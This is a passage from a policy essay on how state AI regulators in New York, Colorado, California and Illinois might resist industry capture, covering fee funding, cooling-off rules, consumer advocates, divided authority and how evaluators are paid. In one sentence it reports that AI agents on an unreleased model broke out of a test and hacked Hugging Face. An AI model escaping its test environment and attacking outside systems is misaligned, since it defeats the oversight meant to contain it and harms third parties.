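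Meanwhile, the Trump administration has continued to oppose state AI laws. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) describes a July proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. In August the Justice Department supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, and Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reported that a federal judge would rule soon. This time the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the court its views without making the department a party, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) explains.

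The department has since widened its focus, creating another task force in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, so a bill that simply cancelled state AI laws looks unlikely to pass soon.

Federal pressure does not clearly fit the definition of capture, because an elected president is applying it. But the Justice Department has taken one company's side in three lawsuits, and a state regulator that gave in to federal pressure could end up with the same rules as a captured one.

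### Requiring a vote on major rules

Some states make legislators approve costly rules before they take effect. Supporters call these laws REINS acts, after a federal bill that Congress has never enacted. Florida's 2010 law covers rules likely to cost more than $1 million over five years. Wisconsin's 2017 law covers rules that would cost businesses and others more than $10 million over two years. Several more states have passed versions since 2024.

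Legislators write vague mandates partly to avoid blame. Requiring them to approve an agency's rules addresses this by making them answer for important choices. The agency could not turn "ethical" into an expensive set of duties unless legislators agreed. The requirement also removes much of the reward for capturing the agency alone.

But a cost threshold mostly requires votes on strict rules, which cost companies money, and usually not on decisions to loosen a rule or leave a problem alone. A company can then block a strict rule by persuading one committee chair not to schedule the vote, just as it could block the renewal of an agency that has an end date. The threshold gives some protection to the smaller firms that Stigler worried about, since a rule that kept them out by raising their costs might also need a vote.

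Florida and Wisconsin both require legislative approval for rules whose cost exceeds a threshold, with contrasting results. In 2017 twelve residents of a Florida nursing home died after a hurricane cut off its air conditioning. The state then wrote rules requiring backup power, and legislators approved them within months. In Wisconsin, the natural resources department stopped work in 2023 on groundwater limits for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, because it estimated that the cost would exceed the threshold. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the requirement matters most where the harm is gradual and voters are not paying attention. Many harms from automated decisions fit that description, unlike a catastrophe involving a frontier model.

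Legislatures that want control over agency rules without holding a full vote have often given a committee the power to veto them, but an interest group can win over a committee more easily than a whole legislature. Courts in several states have rejected these vetoes because they bypass the governor and the other legislators. In 2025, Wisconsin's supreme court struck down a committee's power to block rules indefinitely. REINS acts avoid this problem by requiring the legislature to approve rules through an ordinary bill.

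Colorado's AI rules will eventually need a legislative vote to stay in force, but New York's will not. Every new Colorado rule expires on a set date unless legislators pass a bill to keep it, and rules that the attorney general adopts in December 2026 would last until 15 May 2028. The legislature's lawyers first check whether each rule goes beyond its statute, and legislators usually reject only a few. A business group that loses the argument over naming data sources could therefore make it again to the legislature, without having to sue.

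## Rules on funding, hiring and shared authority

Courts and legislatures mostly check a regulator after it has acted. Legislators can also reduce the risk of capture in advance, with rules on who pays for the regulator, whom it may hire and which other offices see the same information.

### Who pays for the regulator

New York makes large frontier developers pay for the office that oversees them. In the New York State Senate's text, the Department of Financial Services charges them pro rata shares of the full cost of administering the law, and a developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it has paid. The law does not set the basis for dividing the cost. Shares based on revenue would put most of it on the largest companies, while equal shares would favour them, so developers will probably lobby early over the method.

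Staff whose salaries come from five or six firms may begin to think of those firms as customers. The danger is greatest when a firm can take its money elsewhere. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that oversaw savings banks, relied on fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank could leave by changing its type of charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the agency from another regulator. Washington Mutual, the largest bank the agency supervised, provided more than a tenth of the agency's revenue and collapsed in 2008. Senate investigators later criticised the agency for doing little about problems its own examiners had found, and Congress abolished it.

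A developer cannot avoid New York's charge by choosing another overseer. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and six developers pay $1 million each. If one withdrew its models from the state, the other five would pay $1.2 million each and the office's budget would stay the same. A lenient decision would bring the office no extra money.

| Regulator | Who pays | Can a firm choose another regulator? | Who sets the budget |
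|---|---|---|---|
| New York's DIGIT | Large frontier developers | No, if it operates in New York | Governor and legislature |
| Food and Drug Administration, drug reviews | Drug companies pay about two-thirds | No | Congress |
| Office of Thrift Supervision, until 2011 | The savings banks it supervised | Yes, by changing charter | The agency, from its fees |

Compulsory fees can still give an industry influence. Drug companies have paid for part of the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but the fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates review deadlines with the industry, and reviews have become much faster. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that the agency approved an unusual number of drugs just before its deadlines, and that these drugs later had more safety problems. Researchers at the agency disputed the safety finding. New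 York's assessment has no expiry date, so DIGIT will not have to bargain with developers to keep it.

The assessment does not free DIGIT from political pressure, though. New York agencies can spend only what the legislature appropriates, even when companies supply the money, so a developer that wanted a weak office could lobby for a small appropriation. The penalty for not paying is also mild because it equals the sum owed, which a developer could interpret as only the original bill.

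Too little money may be a bigger problem than money from an awkward source. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) notes that government inspectors had repeatedly reported inadequate federal oversight of Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes. State AI officials are short of money too. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a survey of state technology officials in which 56% had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. Those officials mostly manage their state's own use of AI, so the figures are only a rough guide to regulators' funding and staffing.

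### Hiring and cooling-off rules

New York restricts what state employees do after they leave. For two years they may not appear before their old agency or take pay for work on a matter before it, and they may never work on a matter they handled personally. A DIGIT analyst could still join an AI developer the next day, as long as someone else dealt with the department. The rule keeps former officials from exploiting their contacts, but it does little about the hope of an industry job, which is the most likely reason that insurance commissioners who later joined the industry had been more lenient while in office.

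Banning regulators from later working for the companies they oversee would remove the hope of such a job, but it would also put off some good candidates. In a 2011 study, Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that utility commissioners in states with revolving-door laws were less likely to move to private companies afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not explain all of this. Raymond Fisman and colleagues studied similar laws for state legislators and found that fewer new candidates ran for office, with an especially large drop among moderates and independents.

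The deterrent would probably be stronger in AI, because a few companies employ a large share of the people who can evaluate a frontier model. A two-year ban on working for any of them would keep a young researcher out of the field for that long. A state could pay former staff for part of that time, which would not cost much for a small office.

It is also unclear whether technical staff need such a ban. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of banking regulators and found that more of them left for private companies when enforcement was intense. This fits better with banks hiring people who understand demanding rules than with banks rewarding leniency. The results may differ from those for insurance commissioners because commissioners set policy, whereas most of the people in the banking study applied it. If so, the longest bans should apply to the superintendent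 and DIGIT's senior managers.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover what staff own now, and people who have worked at an AI company often hold shares in it, which can be hard to sell if the company is private. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests three rules for private oversight bodies: staff would have to sell such shares, people who had recently worked at frontier developers could not sit on the boards, and the law would cap the proportion of staff with industry experience. A cap would also suit a state office, since it would allow some insiders without letting them become the majority.

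California's rules for AI auditors seem to have weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. The 2025 version, in the California Legislature's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The later digest on CalMatters describes a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, which would let an auditor accept an offer as soon as the audit ends.

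### Meetings and confidential files

A public log of meetings helps outsiders see whom officials listen to. New York already has a partial version in Project Sunlight, a database created by a 2011 ethics law, in which agencies record certain appearances by outsiders over matters such as contracts, rates and rules. A private call about an incident report might well fall outside it. DIGIT could publish the date, participants and general subject of every meeting with a developer or advocacy group without revealing any security weakness. The log would not show what anyone said, and people could avoid it by talking informally. But if DIGIT agreed to let a developer report less often, readers could check who had met before the decision.

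Confidentiality weakens outside scrutiny more when there are few regulated companies. DIGIT's annual report will give only anonymised totals, so readers will not be able to tell whether the office treats one developer more gently than another. If the figures were detailed enough to show this, readers could probably guess the names. An outside reviewer who could read the files under a duty of secrecy would avoid the problem, and states already have officials who do something similar in another field.

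### Publicly funded advocates

Most states fund an office to argue for consumers when an electricity, gas or water company asks to raise its prices. The state's utility commission holds a hearing much like a trial, in which the company must justify its costs. The office's lawyers and accountants can question the company's witnesses and read its confidential documents, usually under an order not to disclose them. Without the office, the commission would hear mainly from the company and from large industrial customers that can afford lawyers.

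The evidence on consumer advocates is fairly encouraging. Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that states with advocates tended to allow electricity companies lower rates of return. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, found that settlements negotiated by Florida's public counsel accounted for roughly three-quarters of the reductions in utility rates there from the 1970s to the early 2000s. In return, the companies often got more freedom in their accounting. But a state that sets up an advocate may already be tougher on utilities, and lower prices today can mean too little investment later.

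Insurance regulation has two other designs. In Texas, the governor appoints a public insurance counsel. In California, a ballot measure that voters passed in 1988 requires insurers seeking new rates to pay the costs of outside groups that contribute substantially to the decision. Most of this money has gone to Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the measure. Insurers complain that its challenges delay decisions. A fund open to any group may therefore end up supporting one group for decades, and that group's priorities may substitute for those of consumers.

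In theory, an advocate is most useful when the regulator leans toward the industry. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988) models a regulator that may identify with the firms, and a hearing at which advocacy groups can act as watchdogs and change the proposed rule. How much this helps depends on how well the groups can supervise, which is consistent with Ayres and Braithwaite's view that a group needs access to the facts.

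Of the state AI laws, Colorado's would benefit most from a publicly funded advocate. Like electricity customers, job applicants rejected by software are scattered and mostly unaware of the rulemaking that affects them. An advocate could argue for them whenever the meaning of "materially influence" came up. The attorney general is supposed to represent the public but also writes the rules, so he cannot easily argue against his own draft.

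The utility advocate model would be harder to apply in New York, because a utility advocate needs a case to join and DIGIT will hold no hearing when it decides what to do about an incident report. The legislature could instead appoint an advocate with the right to read the reports and to object confidentially when DIGIT decides not to pass one to the attorney general.

### Why two regulators may be harder to capture

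The attorney general's role in New York's law shows that a state need not rely on one regulator. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, used a mathematical model to analyse dividing authority among regulators. In the model, a government employs regulators to discover what a firm would prefer to hide, and a regulator may keep quiet in return for a favour. To prevent this, the government must make honesty worth at least as much to the regulator as the favour.

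An example with invented numbers shows why dividing the work helps. A developer may have a fault in its security, its safety testing, or both. Hiding a security fault is worth $10 million to the developer if its testing is sound, but only $4 million if the testing is also faulty, because the testing fault would delay the model anyway. A single regulator who inspects both areas knows which case applies, and when the testing is sound it can hold out for a favour worth almost $10 million. An inspector who sees only security doesn't know whether the testing is sound, so it can ask for no more than $4 million if it wants to be certain the developer will accept. Keeping that inspector honest therefore costs the government less.

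The result depends on the inspector making only safe offers of this kind. Laffont and Martimort found that it held under other changes to the model, but an inspector willing to risk a refusal could still demand $10 million. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that dividing the work between two regulators reduces what a firm gains from its private information but also lowers efficiency. For an AI developer, that might mean preparing similar reports in different forms for two offices.

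#### The bank examiners

State and federal examiners take turns examining the same state-chartered US banks, which provides a rare chance to compare the two regulators. The schedule is set in advance, so a bank cannot pick the easier examiner. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) compares them using confidential supervisory ratings, which run from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one close to failure. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, each examined every 12 or 18 months. The main sample left out banks rated 4 or 5, but Amit Seru, one of the economists, said the results held with those banks included.

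Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks reported more bad loans, held more capital relative to their assets and earned lower returns under federal examiners. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and state examiners' leniency toward an individual bank predicted severe distress at that bank later. This makes it less likely that the federal examiners were simply too harsh.

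The reasons for the leniency are less clear, and Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation. In their 2012 abstract, they wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. By April 2013, they attributed the gap to how much regulators cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption, including the revolving door, as an explanation. The study, published in its final version in 2014, is therefore good evidence that state regulators can be more lenient than federal ones but weak evidence that industry captured them.

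Both explanations could apply to state AI offices. A governor who wants AI companies to bring jobs may prefer a lenient regulator even without any pressure from the companies, and a small office will miss problems that a larger one would find. But federal regulators may not be stricter. The federal government is currently pressing states to be more lenient on AI.

Every bank in the study had two sets of examiners, so the study cannot show how banks with only one would have fared. It does show that a second examiner makes the first one's leniency visible if someone can compare their records. The four economists could do this because they had access to confidential data. At least two of them were at Federal Reserve banks, where the association of state bank supervisors sent its comments on the paper (CSBS 2012). New York could give vetted researchers similar access to DIGIT's files after a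 few years.

#### New York's two offices

New York divides the work differently from the model, in which each regulator discovers something for itself. Only DIGIT receives the incident reports, so a developer that wanted to suppress one would not also need to win over the attorney general.

A new unit in the attorney general's office should help. Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit on 17 November 2026, headed by Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division. StateScoop reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the frontier-model law, supply technical expertise to other investigations and help enforce laws on chatbots and harmful intimate images. With its own technical staff, the office will not have to accept DIGIT's opinion of what a report means. The unit can also work from the documents developers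 must publish, because a large developer that breaks its own framework is liable whether or not DIGIT says anything.

Voters elect the attorney general, while the governor appoints the superintendent who oversees DIGIT. The two offices may also have different sources of funding. The Department of Financial Services collects the assessment on developers to pay for administering the law, so the assessment probably does not cover the attorney general's unit. An interest group would have to influence each office in a different way.

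The remaining weakness is that developers don't have to send incident reports to the attorney general. New York could require this, as Illinois does, by amending one sentence of its law. Until then, DIGIT could adopt a policy of forwarding every report, because the law lets it share reports at its discretion.

#### Sharing reports between states

The same discretion might let New York share reports with other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them securely through a platform that financial regulators already have. Narayan stresses the risks of models that companies use internally before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running mostly on an unreleased research model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

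New York, California and Illinois all receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks. Sharing them would bring New York closer to the bank examiners' arrangement and let officials see whether a developer had described the same event differently in each state. A lenient office would also know that officials in other states had read the report.

The main difficulty is keeping shared reports secret. New York's law protects a report from disclosure under the state's own public-records law, but it does not override the records law of another state that receives the report. New York would need an agreement with each state, and probably some changes in the other states' laws. Each office may also assume that another is investigating.

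### Licensed private overseers

Hadfield and Clark propose dividing oversight further, among competing private regulators. Governments would set the results they want and license the regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to hire a regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of those companies.

Proponents of having private regulators compete to oversee AI companies argue that this could make capture easier to detect. The government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and would get information from several sources. Each regulator would also have a reason to expose a competitor that cheated. Proponents accept that private regulators need to sell their services, so they might help companies evade the government's goals. They also accept that competition may fail where only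 two or three companies build a type of AI, which is close to the situation in frontier AI.

| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Main protection against leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Government measures results and can withdraw a licence |
| *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* | No, but members gain protection from some lawsuits | Withdrawing a licence ends that protection for all of the overseer's clients |
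| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Yes, if they are large | The auditor's fee may not depend on the result |
| California's SB 813 | No | The same rule on fees, and the state can end an overseer's designation |

The usual objection is that developers would choose the most lenient overseer, since all four schemes let them choose. Evidence from banking suggests that this danger is real. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that banks' ratings tended to improve after they switched charters, and that banks that had switched failed more often than others with the same ratings.

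Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, not on strictness, because any that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. That works if the government can measure the results, as it can by counting accidents involving self-driving cars. But catastrophes involving frontier models are so rare that a careless regulator and a careful one could both have spotless records for years. For the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark would have a public expert group judge whether a private regulator's tests justify "high confidence". That is sensible, but it would give developers a reason to influence the expert group.

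Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes making lenient oversight risky for the companies. Under its voluntary scheme, certified developers could not be sued over harm that users cause by misusing their models. If a lax overseer certified a company whose model then did serious damage, the state could withdraw the overseer's licence, and every company it had certified would lose that protection. Careful companies would therefore avoid a lax overseer. But the threat becomes less believable as more companies join the same overseer, because a state would hesitate to expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and developers would know that.

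#### California's law on verifiers

California adopted a cautious version of this idea on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess and must report changes in their funding each year. No developer has to hire one. A completed audit would be relevant evidence in a lawsuit but would not settle the case, a much weaker protection than Ball's. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill with AB 1405, the law on auditors.

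The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill, which would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, with two seats for AI businesses, one for civil society and one for workers. The advocacy group Encode objected that the governor would appoint too many of the members, and State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to give one appointment each to the speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the 24 August amendments, which removed the commission and the standards.

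The industry got much of what it wanted, but a commission with guaranteed seats for AI companies would also have given them a permanent say over the standards. Under the final law, the working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency need only consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate".

#### Who should pay the evaluators

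Few organisations can do this work yet. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Organisations that can do the work may depend on the companies for more than fees. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the research organisation METR used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, paid for by OpenAI, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's funding does not show that METR was lenient, but few evaluators could afford such an investigation without the company's help.

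The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because AI companies still choose their own. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a similar proposal that Anthropic made in June 2026, for government or pooled funding that would keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

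An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good reason to think that how auditors are paid matters. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

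New York could raise such a fund by adding the evaluators' fees to its existing assessment on large developers, and DIGIT could assign an evaluator to each company. The gain might be smaller than with pollution, which is much easier to measure twice than the risk from an AI model. Random assignment would also need more than one or two qualified evaluators with no ties to the company they were judging.
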